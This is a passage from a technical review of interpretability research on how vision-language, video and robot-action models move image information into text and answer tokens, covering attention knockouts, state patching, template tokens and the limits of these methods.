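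Blocking the object tokens in all layers reduced box accuracy to nearly zero and relation accuracy towards chance. Blocking a random set of the same size reduced accuracy less. The model therefore needs the object tokens for both tasks, but it tolerates a block over a few layers better when it only has to give a relation.

Part of this difference may come from the scoring. A model that has lost some information about an object's position may still answer correctly that the object is on the left, even though the box it predicts will miss the object. A model is also often right when it guesses between a few relations, but almost never when it guesses a box.

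Two further studies examine how the position reaches the answer, and they emphasise different parts of the network. Neither blocks attention edges in its main experiments. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, argue that the model attaches the position to the word for the object. In their main test, the model receives a photograph and its mirror image with the same question. At one layer, the researchers replace some of the hidden states from the original run with those from the mirrored run, and measure

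$$\text{belief shift} = \frac{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{swapped}}}{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{mirrored}}}$$

where each *P* is the probability of the original correct answer. A value of 0 means that the swap had no effect, and 1 means that the model answered as it would for the mirrored picture.

Swapping the image tokens had a strong effect in the lower layers, but the effect faded after the middle layers. Swapping all the text tokens had the reverse pattern. Swapping only the object words, such as "dog" and "cat", changed the answer in a narrow band of middle layers. This matches the text-mediated route, in which position information moves from the image into the object words and then to later tokens.

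Kang, Chen and colleagues then isolated the position from the rest of the word's hidden state. They placed *N* different objects in each cell of a 4 × 4 grid and recorded the hidden state φ of the object's word. Subtracting the object's average state over all cells and then averaging over objects gives what they call a spatial ID for each cell:

$$\Delta(i,j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{o=1}^{N}\left(\phi_o(i,j) - \bar{\phi}_o\right)$$

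Across 11 models, adding spatial IDs chosen to reverse the answer reversed it for a median of 64.6% of questions, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length. The position encoded in the object word can therefore control the answer. However, the added vectors may be unnaturally strong. In a related test on 100 photographs, the researchers scaled them to five times the length of the original hidden state. The mirror swap is better evidence about normal processing because it uses only states the model itself produced.

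Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) look at the image side in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*. Their simplest pictures show three coloured squares in a line, and the question asks for the colour of the square next to another one. The answer is usually a colour that the question doesn't mention. Their main results are for Qwen2-VL-7B, which has 28 layers.

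The first experiment replaced the hidden state at the last position with the one from a run with different colours and a different direction. Replacing it at layers up to 19 had no effect. At layers 20 to 22, the model gave the colour of the square in its own picture that was in the same place as the other run's answer. From layer 23, it gave the other run's colour. The last position thus first receives something like "the third square" and then retrieves that square's colour.

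To see where the order comes from, Cui and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the image tokens as they leave the projector. The classifiers distinguished the first, second and third objects almost perfectly. They also classified background tokens consistently, in strips across the picture in line with each object. Swapping only the tokens for the left and right squares didn't reliably change the answer, but swapping the whole strips did, up to about layer 23.

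When Cui and colleagues removed the order from the encoder's output, accuracy dropped substantially but stayed above chance. The language model then rebuilt the order on the squares' tokens, between layers 11 and 20. The researchers call this rebuilding a backup for the main signal from the encoder.

Strengthening the order signal in all the image tokens of real photographs, by an amount chosen separately for each item, raised the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-2B from 60% to 82%, while using random directions instead raised it to only 65%. The questions named both objects, so the encoder's signal also matters for ordinary relation questions.

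The two accounts are partly compatible. Cui and colleagues show where the position information is before it leaves the image tokens, and Kang, Chen and colleagues show where it arrives in the text. The information could start in the encoder's strips and end up in an object word such as "dog". But Kang, Chen and colleagues' simple derivation assumes that the object word gets the position from the object's own patch. In the experiments by Cui and colleagues, that patch did not carry enough information to determine the answer.

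The results also differ in timing. Image tokens stopped influencing the answer after the middle layers in the mirror test, but influenced it until about layer 23 of 28 with the coloured squares. This could be because the questions differ. When a question names both objects, each has a word that can take in its position. When the target is "the square to the left", the model has to find the square first and then return to the image for its colour. The two tests also used different models, so separating these possible causes would require testing one model on both kinds of question.

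Knockout results favour the text-mediated route for questions that name both objects, since cutting image→question attention greatly reduced Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy in tests by Salazar and colleagues. The strips may also help explain why *Grounding Isn't Knowing* found relations so stable, because blocking an object's tokens leaves the strips in the background unblocked. They can't be the complete explanation, since blocking the object tokens at every layer brought accuracy close to chance. The background may contain information about where the objects are, but the model still needs the object tokens to identify which one is the dog.

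### Choosing between two descriptions

When the prompt contains the possible answers, image information can go directly to the relevant words. *From Vision to Language* (Testa, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with videos. Each prompt contains 16 frames, an instruction to choose the correct description, and two Italian sentences that differ in one detail. For example, a girl walks "on a carpet" in one sentence and "on a path" in the other. The detail concerns a spatial relation, a cause or the order of events, with 1,600 pairs of each type.

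They blocked one part of the text from attending to the video at all layers at once, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two full sentences as its reply. The table gives accuracy without a block, then the change in percentage points when each part is blocked. "All user text" covers the instruction and both options.

| Model and type | No video | With video | Instruction | Option A | Option B | All user text | Reply |
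|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, spatial | 54% | 67% | +0.1 | −5.0 | −2.6 | −11.8 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, causal | 62% | 81% | −0.8 | −7.9 | −4.9 | −15.5 | +0.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, spatial | 55% | 68% | −0.6 | −7.9 | −6.5 | −10.6 | −1.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, causal | 66% | 81% | −0.3 | −8.8 | −8.5 | −12.6 | +0.2 |

Blocking the user text from attending to the video removed roughly 80–90% of the video's contribution to accuracy, even though the reply could still attend to the video directly. Blocking the reply from attending to the video removed almost none of it. Within the user text, the answer options matter far more than the instruction. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that the correct option receives image information in LLaVA.

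This is strong evidence for the text-mediated route in this task, but the task also makes that route more likely. The reply repeats one of the options almost word for word, so the model can take the visual information from the matching words in the prompt, which an open question doesn't provide.

Blocking a single option also makes the comparison uneven, because only one of the two sentences can then use information from the video. On spatial questions, blocking option A changed 24.6% of LLaVA-OneVision's answers, slightly more than blocking all the user text (23.8%), but accuracy fell less. Some of the changed answers are therefore probably due to this imbalance rather than to the amount of visual information lost.

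Testa and colleagues also blocked different kinds of word in the options separately. Nouns were consistently among the most affected, and verbs mattered more when the task concerned the order of events. They measured the change in each sentence's probability, and blocking nouns often lowered the probability of both the correct and the incorrect sentence. The results show that nouns take in visual information, but a drop in both probabilities need not affect the choice between the sentences.

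The questions about the order of events provide little evidence about the route. With the video, Qwen2.5-VL reached 43% accuracy and LLaVA-OneVision 44%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Much of this shortfall comes from the wording. On the 523 pairs containing "while", accuracy was 13% and 17%. When the models answered with the letter A or B instead, accuracy on the order questions rose to 77% and 73%. A knockout based on sentence probabilities therefore starts from a score that already reflects a preference for certain phrases.

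The study also reports that the effects appear in the middle-to-late layers. This range comes from applying the logit lens while the block covered every layer, so it shows where the effects become visible rather than where the transfer happens.

### Comparing the layers

The table gives each layer range as a percentage of the network's depth, from the start of the range's first layer to the end of its last. Layers are numbered from zero. "Later positions" means every position after the image.

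| Task and model | Edge or states tested | Share of depth | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object, LLaVA-1.5-7B | object tokens→last | 47–78% | overlapping windows of about ten layers |
| Identifying a famous subject, LLaVA-1.5-7B | image→later positions | 47–66% | from each layer onward, and from the bottom up |
| Drawing a box, LLaVA-1.5-13B | object tokens→later positions | 40–50% | groups of four layers |
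| Relating two objects, LLaVA-1.5-13B | object tokens→later positions | early and middle groups, with small effects | groups of four layers |
| Relating two named objects, several models | hidden states of object words | a band in the middle | swap at one layer, no knockout |
| Colour of a neighbouring square, Qwen2-VL-7B | hidden state of the last position | 71–82% for the order | swap at one layer, no knockout |
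| Choosing a description, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B | video→options | not located | all layers at once |

The schedule alone could explain the differences between the first three rows. If the essential transfer took place at layers 15–20, both a window covering layers 15–24 and a block from layer 15 onward would detect it. A group of four layers gives a narrower range than a window of ten even when the underlying transfer is the same. These rows therefore don't show that a model uses earlier layers to draw boxes than to name objects. The comparison by Schaumlöffel and colleagues is more reliable because it uses one schedule for both tasks. It suggests that drawing boxes requires later layers in addition to those used for naming.

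The choice of which attention edges to block matters just as much. Neo and colleagues and Schaumlöffel and colleagues both had LLaVA-1.5 name objects. Neo and colleagues blocked attention to the image only from the last position and found the largest effects in the middle-to-late layers, while Schaumlöffel and colleagues also blocked it from the question and found them in the early-to-middle layers. Both results can be correct if the question receives image information first and the last position receives it later.

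The late range for the coloured squares has a similar explanation. Swapping the state of the last position shows when information has arrived there, which can be many layers after it left the image. This range therefore can't be compared with the layers at which question tokens take information from the image.

Two results differ even though their knockout schedules are nearly the same. LLaVA-1.5-7B's ability to identify famous subjects collapsed when the text lost access to the image in the upper half of the network. Zhang and colleagues removed the image from the upper half of LLaVA-v1.6-13B without reducing accuracy on their six types of question. Recognising a particular face or landmark may need more processing than telling wood from metal, but the two models also differ in size, depth and image resolution.

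## How the transfer differs between models

Most traces so far come from LLaVA or models with similar architectures. Other designs change what information an attention edge can carry.

| Design choice | In LLaVA-1.5 | Alternative | Why the route could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training of the language model | text first, images later | text and images from the start | the model may keep images and text in separate formats and need a place to convert one into the other |
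| Image encoder | learned to match images with captions | produces codes for local features | the meaning of the picture has to form inside the language model |
| Visual input | one image | several video frames | image tokens in later frames can read earlier frames |
| Attention mask | causal | image and text read each other | image tokens can take in the instruction |

### A single token between image and text

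*The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) compares models with different training histories. Chameleon and Emu3 were trained on text and images from the start and can generate both. LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U build on a text-only language model, although Janus and VILA-U can also generate images.

In all these models, a template token marks the end of the image. It can attend to every image token but not to the question, which comes later. Serra and colleagues ran two separate attention knockouts. One blocked all later text tokens from attending to the end-of-image token. The other blocked the same text tokens from attending to the image tokens but left their attention to the end-of-image token intact.

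The table gives scores on 2,000 questions about photographs (VQAv2) and 2,000 captions (COCO). The caption score measures agreement with captions written by people. Serra and colleagues don't report the image cut for Chameleon-34B.

| Model | VQAv2, no cut | End token cut | Image cut | COCO, no cut | End token cut | Image cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
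| Chameleon-34B | 0.59 | 0.39 | – | 0.47 | 0.01 | – |
| Emu3-8B | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Janus-1.3B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| VILA-U-7B | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

In Chameleon-7B, blocking attention to the end-of-image token reduced performance more than blocking attention to all the image tokens. Image information therefore reaches the text mainly through that token. In the four models built on a text-only language model, blocking attention to the end-of-image token made almost no difference.

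The results for Emu3 are mixed. Serra and colleagues write that the end-of-image cut did more damage than the image cut in both Chameleon and Emu3, but their figures show that the image cut did more damage to Emu3 on VQAv2. One possible reason is that the end-of-image token has to summarise the image before the question appears, so the summary may lack the detail needed to answer it, although Chameleon-7B has the same limitation and still relied mainly on the token. Another possible reason is that the researchers fine-tuned Emu3 themselves, partly on VQAv2 questions, because the released versions specialised in either generating or understanding images.

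Pixtral and VILA-U still answered more than a third of the questions correctly without access to the image tokens, which a model can do by guessing "yes" or "no". LLaVA-OneVision and Janus scored 0.00, which suggests that the cut stopped them from giving any usable answers. Serra and colleagues report no scores for a blank image, so it is unclear how much of each drop in score comes from missing visual information.

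Interchange patching supports the special role of the end-of-image token in Chameleon and Emu3. Serra and colleagues gave the models a picture of one animal and replaced the token's hidden state with one from a picture of another. From about 30% of the network's depth onward, the swap made the new animal more probable than the original in about 90% of cases for Chameleon and 75% for Emu3. It had no measurable effect in LLaVA-OneVision. A swap in lower layers probably does little because later layers can still add information from the original image to the token's hidden state.

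Chameleon and Emu3 can also learn to do without this route. After Serra and colleagues fine-tuned them on 15,000 examples with the end-of-image token masked, blocking attention to that token lowered their scores much less, leaving them close to the scores without blocking. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did not remove the dependence on the token. The architecture therefore allows other routes, and training determines which one the model uses.

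It is less clear which part of the training matters. Serra and colleagues suggest that three factors contribute: generating images, training on both images and text from the start, and using an encoder that captures local features. Janus and VILA-U show that generating images isn't enough by itself. Chameleon and Emu3 combine all three factors, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the other two.

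### Which heads and text tokens receive the image

The end-of-image token comes before the question, but template tokens after the question can also carry image information, and these matter in LLaVA-type models too. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, studied ten models from the LLaVA, InternVL2.5 and Qwen2-VL families. They asked each model to name the main object in a photograph in one word, and used 200 photographs whose main object the model named correctly.

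They first cut off the image from one attention head at a time. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the effect in 80% of cases, probably because other heads compensated. They therefore cut many heads at once, in random combinations, and used linear regression to estimate what each head contributes:

$$\hat{\pi}(x) = b + \sum_n \theta_n x_n$$

Here *x*<sub>n</sub> is 1 if head *n* can read the image and 0 if it can't. The quantity π is the score of the correct word before the softmax, rescaled to be 0 when every head is cut and 1 when none are. The coefficient θ<sub>n</sub> is the head's estimated contribution. A head with a coefficient of 0.04 adds 4% of the full range when it can read the image, regardless of which other heads can read it.

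For each photograph, the researchers ran the model 10,000 times with a random 75% of its heads cut. They fitted the regression on 8,000 runs and tested it on the other 2,000. On average, it explained between 77% and 92% of the variance, depending on the model. This precision takes a lot of compute, about 0.8 hours of GPU time per photograph for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

They also blocked the transfer differently, replacing the keys and values of the image tokens with averages over 100 photographs instead of adding −∞ to the attention scores. Text tokens can still attend to image tokens but receive no information specific to the picture. This avoids shifting all the attention onto the text, the side effect that makes early knockouts in LLaVA hard to interpret.

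Opening a small set of heads restored 80% of the score, but closing the same set left a good part of it intact. Reducing the score by 80% required closing many more heads, so the models have spare heads that can perform the same function. The gap between the number of heads needed to restore the answer and the number needed to remove it grew with model size.

To find which text tokens receive image information, Kim, Kang and colleagues kept only the smallest set of heads that restored 80% of the score, then cut off one text token at a time from the image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, cutting off the final colon hurt performance most, followed by pieces of the role marker "ASSISTANT" just before it. Cutting off the words of the question from the image had no significant effect.

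When only the colon and two tokens from "ASSISTANT" could attend to the image, the model kept 97.7% of the score it had with this set of heads. In the other nine models, the tokens that received image information were again mainly role markers and the token in the last position. Letting only the important tokens attend to the image preserved between 82% and 99% of the score.

Kim, Kang and colleagues infer that the meaning of the question first moves to these template tokens, which then select the relevant image information. Chameleon's end-of-image token can't select information this way because it comes before the question.

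This result differs from that of Zhang and colleagues, who found that image information travels through the text tokens, perhaps because this question, like those of Neo and colleagues, doesn't name the object. The question tokens may also carry a redundant copy of the image information, supplied by heads that were left out because the selection keeps only the smallest sufficient set.

### What an open template token does to a trace

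These findings weaken conclusions from studies that leave template tokens unblocked. If LLaVA-1.5 gives the same answer after a researcher cuts image→last, the information may have gone from the image to "ASSISTANT" and then to the colon, without passing through the question. The same path may also explain an unchanged answer after a cut of image→question.

Kim, Kang and colleagues use this to explain why most answers stayed intact when Neo and colleagues blocked only the last position. Salazar and colleagues also left the path open when they compared the direct and text-mediated routes.

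Template tokens before the question can play a different role from those after it, so a complete trace should block attention to the image from each group separately, and then from both groups and the last position together.

### Attention weight was again a poor guide

Kim, Kang and colleagues found no significant correlation between how much a head contributed to the answer and how much it attended to the image. In the LLaVA models, many heads in the early layers attended strongly to the image but contributed little. The researchers suspect this is because the image encoder has already processed the picture.

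For individual image tokens, attention was a better guide, with a correlation of 0.70 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The researchers calculated this figure after weighting the raw attention by the measured importance of each head and each receiving text token, so it already includes results from their knockout experiments. Even with this weighting, many image tokens with high attention contributed nothing.

In the middle and upper layers of Chameleon-7B, the last image token received 66–86% of the text's attention to the image and the end-of-image token. Serra and colleagues found that blocking attention to the last image token lowered the VQAv2 score only from 0.51 to 0.42, while blocking attention to the end-of-image token lowered it to 0.25.

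### Video adds an edge between frames

A video model receives several frames in order, so image tokens in later frames can read those in earlier ones. In *Map the Flow*, Kim, Kim and Han (2025) traced this edge between frames along with the usual three. They fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT-7B on video and gave it eight frames of 144 tokens each. They took multiple-choice questions from TVBench, a benchmark about movement and the order of events. Like Zhang and colleagues in their image study, they kept only the questions the model answered correctly, used nine-layer windows and measured the relative change in probability.

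Information moved between frames mainly in layers 6–15 of 32, counting from 1. It moved from the frames to the question in layers 6–20, and from the question to the last position in layers 16–25. The probability of the correct option at the last position began to rise around layer 20. These layer ranges are approximate because the windows are wide and the researchers grouped the results in blocks of five layers.

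They also cut the edges from frames to later frames in the lower or upper half of the network and measured accuracy. All answers were correct before the cut, so a drop to random guessing would lower accuracy by 50 points with two options and 75 points with four. The last column, calculated from their figures, divides the accuracy lost by cutting the lower half by this drop to random guessing.

| Task | Options | Loss, lower half cut | Loss, upper half cut | Lower-half loss as a share of the loss from guessing |
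|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell an action from its reverse | 2 | 24.1 points | 0.5 points | 48% |
| Say which action came first | 2 | 20.2 points | 0.7 points | 40% |
| Say how the scene changed | 2 | 18.0 points | 0.8 points | 36% |
| Say which way an object moved | 4 | 44.8 points | 1.7 points | 60% |
| Count moving objects | 4 | 60.8 points | 1.2 points | 81% |

The comparison between frames therefore happens almost entirely in the lower half. The model can also compare frames in its text tokens, which draw on each frame separately, and this may explain why the cut left many answers intact. The same cut had little effect on the original LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which lacks the extra training on video. Kim, Kim and Han conclude that video training teaches the model to combine frames inside the image tokens.

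The route from there depends on the task. For questions about actions and scenes, most of the video information went straight to the correct option. For questions about moving objects, it first went to the rest of the question, which names the object, and then to the correct option.

The route changed again when the options were removed and the model had to complete a sentence such as "The gray cube moves to the". The last position then received video information directly in the middle layers. The same model can therefore appear to transfer video information through the text with one prompt and more directly with another, so comparisons between models need to use the same prompt format.

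Kim, Kim and Han also tested whether the edges they had identified were enough. They kept these edges, which made up 42% of the total in the 7B model, and closed the others. Accuracy on TVBench fell only from 51.5% to 51.2%, but it dropped to 40.1% when they closed the same number of edges at random. Results for three other video models were similar.

The researchers chose the layers using one of the TVBench tasks, so that benchmark isn't a fully independent test. Accuracy also fell only slightly on two other benchmarks, from 30.2% to 29.2% on TOMATO and from 46.1% to 45.5% on LongVideoBench. These edges are therefore enough for most of the model's performance. The random cut is a weak comparison, though, because it can break connections that any task needs.

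### When the image can read the instruction

Vision-language-action models take an image and an instruction and produce movements for a robot. They output action tokens, which encode the movement, instead of an answer, so the edges of interest end at the action tokens. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenVLA, which has a causal mask, with π<sub>0.5</sub>, in which image and text tokens can attend to each other.

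Blocking attention to image tokens can remove different information in LLaVA and π<sub>0.5</sub>. In LLaVA, an image token's hidden state doesn't depend on the user's question. In π<sub>0.5</sub>, it can also encode the instruction, so the image→action path may carry information from both the image and the instruction. To separate the two, a researcher has to block attention between image and text tokens in both directions during prefill.

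Shi and colleagues did this at all layers, and separately blocked the action tokens from attending to the text or the image. The table gives success rates over 200 simulated runs on each of four sets of tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. LIBERO-10 contains longer tasks, most with two steps.

| Model | Edges cut | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | none | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
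| π<sub>0.5</sub> | between image and text | 0.0% | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | text→action | 39.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | image→action | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | between image and text, and text→action | 71.5% | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% |
| OpenVLA | none | 58.0% | 74.5% | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| OpenVLA | between image and text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
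| OpenVLA | text→action | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | image→action | 1.0% | 16.0% | 44.0% | 32.5% |

OpenVLA needs the text-mediated route and also uses the direct one. Shi and colleagues conclude that π<sub>0.5</sub> depends mainly on the image→action route, and that this limits the role of language.

The Goal tasks suggest that language does matter to π<sub>0.5</sub>. All ten start from the same scene, so the image alone doesn't tell the robot what to do. Yet the model succeeded in 96.5% of runs when the action tokens couldn't read the text, so the instruction must have reached them through the image tokens. When Shi and colleagues also blocked that path, success fell to 10.5%, about what a robot would achieve by picking one of the ten tasks at random. This route from text through image tokens is the reverse of the one in LLaVA.

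On LIBERO-10, cutting the edges between image and text reduced success to zero, but also cutting the edges from text to action brought it back to 71.5%. Missing information can't explain the initial failure, since the second cut removes even more information. The first cut probably leaves the text tokens in an abnormal state, which then disrupts the action tokens that attend to them.

Template tokens also matter in π<sub>0.5</sub>. Cutting all text→action edges lowered performance by an average of 13.8 points across the four sets, while cutting only those from the instruction tokens lowered it by 1.3 points. Most of the drop therefore depends on also cutting the edges from the start marker and the line break after the instruction.

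These percentages aren't comparable with accuracy on visual questions, because a robot acts many times in each run and one bad movement can spoil the rest of it.

### Layer positions as a share of depth

Layer 20 is near the top of a 28-layer model but halfway up a 40-layer one, so researchers often compare positions as a share of depth. *Map the Flow* used the same tasks and windows for all four of its video models, which makes them fairly easy to compare. The table numbers layers from 1 and gives their share of depth in brackets.

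| Video model | Number of layers | Frame→later frame | Video→question | Question→last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 32 | 6–15 (16–47%) | 6–20 (16–63%) | 16–25 (47–78%) |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 40 | 6–15 (13–38%) | 6–20 (13–50%) | 16–30 (38–75%) |
| Mini-InternVL-4B | 32 | 6–15 (16–47%) | 6–20 (16–63%) | 11–30 (31–94%) |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 28 | 1–15 (0–54%) | 6–20 (18–71%) | 21–28 (71–100%) |

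The transfers occur in the same order in all four models, but their positions don't simply scale with depth. Video-to-question transfer spans layers 6–20 in every model, so it ends halfway through the 13B model but 71% of the way through VideoLLaMA3. Blocks of five layers are too coarse to show whether the transfer happens at the same absolute layers, so reporting both layer numbers and percentages is safer.

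VideoLLaMA3 also differs in its early layers. Blocking later frames from attending to earlier frames around layers 1–5 lowered the probability of its answer by 65%, compared with 4% or less in the other three models. Its frames may exchange information in earlier layers than theirs do, or the block may simply disrupt the computation.

The image results fall into similar ranges. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the dip that Zhang and colleagues linked to the relevant objects comes from a window covering 15–38% of the depth, which is within the video→question range of the 13B video model. Both models build on a version of Vicuna-13B. When LLaVA-1.5-7B was asked to name a dog and a boat, the five most important heads for each photograph were at 44–66% of the depth. This is later, but these heads mainly send information to the role marker and the last position, not to the question.

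The underlying language model may partly determine where the transfer happens. Kim, Kang and colleagues found that the important attention heads had similar positions in LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, which share the same language models. In the other model families, the important heads were also in the middle and later layers, but their exact distribution varied.

### Which models researchers can trace

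Attention knockout changes the computation inside each layer, so it requires access to a model's weights. Outsiders can't use it on commercial models available only through an online interface. The models compared here all date from 2025 or earlier, and most have between 1 and 13 billion parameters, with Chameleon-34B the largest. The largest model in any knockout study described so far is InternVL2-76B, which Kaduri and colleagues traced as it described images.

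Model size could affect how well knockout detects the transfer, as well as the transfer itself. Kim, Kang and colleagues found more spare heads in larger models, so knocking out a few heads may do less damage in a large model than in a small one, even if the information normally takes the same route in both.

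## Testing whether a blocked route is the one the model normally uses

A knockout shows whether a model can answer without an edge, but not whether it uses that edge when nothing is blocked. If blocking an edge does no harm, the model may still normally use that edge and rely on another route only when it is blocked. A harmful block is also ambiguous, because it can disrupt the computation as well as remove information.

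### Backup behaviour in text-only models

Wang, Variengien and colleagues came across this problem in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) while studying how GPT-2 small, a text-only model with 12 layers, picks the right name to finish a sentence. For example, if Mary and John go to a store and John gives someone a drink, the last word should be "Mary". Near the top of the network, three attention heads copy the right name to the last position. The researchers switched off all three by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences containing unrelated names. The model's preference for "Mary" over "John", measured as the difference between their scores before the softmax, fell by only 5%.

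Other heads had taken over from the ones that were knocked out. Wang and colleagues examined the eight with the most direct influence on the answer after the knockout. Before the knockout, four of these had behaved much like the original heads, while the other four had attended to and copied names in different ways. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks with spare capacity.

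Dropout can't be the only cause, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters trained without dropout. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. In one example, after they replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely word, also lowered it less.

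At the middle layers, these two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost score. Suppose a layer adds 2.0 to the score of the right word. If every later layer stayed the same, removing it would lower the score by 2.0. McGrath and colleagues call this drop the layer's direct effect. If the later layers restore 70% of the drop, the score falls by only 0.6, which is the total effect. A knockout measures the total effect, so it can make an important edge look unimportant.

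### States the model never normally has

Like other interventions, a knockout also puts the model into states it never reaches in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural states all lie within a circle of radius *r* around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the state (*r*, 0) and the second from (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is outside the circle, 1.41*r* from the centre. The researchers also measured such shifts in real language models, using three common kinds of intervention.

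An unnatural state is harmless if whatever is unusual about it doesn't affect the later layers. It is misleading if it activates a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs and that part happens to produce the expected answer. The researcher would then mistake that part for the mechanism the model normally uses.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect when an intervention succeeds through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. They planted hidden pathways in four text-only models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways did nothing on any of the test prompts, so Liu and Chen knew exactly which interventions depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", one obvious warning sign, the distance between the altered state and the nearest natural one, was worse than guessing at identifying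 these misleading successes in every model.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of the successful interventions depended on neurons outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one intervention on a grammar task, but there the researchers had excluded the genuine direction and then searched for others that change the answer. Plain swaps of hidden states involve no such search, so they seem less risky. The check can miss unnatural combinations of neurons that are each within their natural range, so the low figures don't rule them out.

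### Three tests on the same tasks

Salazar and colleagues combined knockout with two kinds of patching to separate what a vision-language model normally uses from what it can manage with. They tested three tasks, mainly on Qwen3-VL-4B:

- recognition, such as naming the shape in a picture or the object someone is holding;
- relations, which means saying where one object is relative to another;
- localization, which means saying where a single object is in the picture.

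Each task had a synthetic version with 400 pictures of coloured shapes and a version with more natural images. The natural versions contained 146 questions for recognition, 1,846 for relations and 3,407 for localization.

The first test, interchange patching, requires two pictures that give different answers to the same question. For synthetic images, the researchers changed the shape but kept its colour and position for recognition questions, and moved a shape for localization and relation questions. For photographs, they paired images of different objects for recognition questions, and mirrored the image for questions whose answer was "left" or "right". They kept only pairs for which the model answered both questions correctly.

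As the model then processes one picture, the researchers replace some of its hidden states with those from the run on the other picture. They do this separately for the image tokens, the question tokens and the last position. Each replacement state is natural by itself because it comes from a real run, but the combination is unusual, since the question tokens may now hold information about a different picture than the image tokens do.

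The second test applies attention knockout at all layers to the edges image→last, image→question and question→last. For the third test, the researchers gave the model an image of random noise and inserted, at all layers, the question tokens' hidden states from a run on the real picture. This shows whether the question tokens hold enough image information for the model to answer without the image tokens.

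### The restoration score

Interchange patching needs a measure of how far the answer moves towards the other picture. Salazar and colleagues use

$$\text{restoration score} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{original}}}{P_{\text{other}} - P_{\text{original}}}$$

Each *P* is the probability of the other picture's answer. *P*<sub>original</sub> comes from an ordinary run on the original picture, *P*<sub>other</sub> from an ordinary run on the other picture, and *P*<sub>patched</sub> from the run with replaced states.

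Suppose the original picture shows a circle and the other shows a square. The model gives "square" a probability of 0.02 for the original picture and 0.92 for the other. When the researchers replace the original image tokens' states at layer 10 with those from the other picture, the probability becomes 0.65. The score is (0.65 − 0.02) / (0.92 − 0.02) = 0.70, so the swap moved the probability 70% of the way to its value for the other picture. A score of 0 means the swap had no effect, and 1 means the model answered as it would for the other picture.

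The researchers set scores below 0 to 0 and scores above 1 to 1. This mostly matters when *P*<sub>other</sub> and *P*<sub>original</sub> are close, because dividing by a tiny difference can produce extreme values.

The score can also be low when the right information is present. It was only 0.08 in the noise test on synthetic localization, even though accuracy was 100%. The model's most probable word was "center" for 399 of the 400 pictures, which left little probability for "top", "bottom", "left" or "right", but the correct direction always ranked highest among those four. It therefore helps to report both the score and the answers.

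### What Qwen3-VL-4B normally uses

The table combines results from the three tests for open questions. The second column gives the share of answers that followed the question tokens when the researchers replaced those tokens' states at every layer. The other answers followed the image tokens. The next three columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after a cut at all layers. The last column gives accuracy on questions the model had answered correctly, when it was given a noise image and the question states from the real picture.

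| Pictures and task | Follows question tokens | image→last cut | image→question cut | question→last cut | Noise image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic recognition | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Synthetic relations | 98% | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Synthetic localization | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Natural recognition | 3% | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 | 81.9% |
| Natural relations | 91% | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 | 94.9% |
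| Natural localization | 90% | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 | 95.8% |

For relations, image information reaches the answer mainly through the question tokens. Swapping states at a single layer shows the order of this transfer. The answer changes when the swap replaces the image tokens' states in the lower layers, the question tokens' states in the middle layers, or the last position's state in later layers.

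For recognition, replacing the question tokens' states at any single layer had no effect. When Salazar and colleagues replaced them at all layers, only 2 of 61 answers about photographs followed the replacement states. The researchers conclude that recognition normally uses the direct route.

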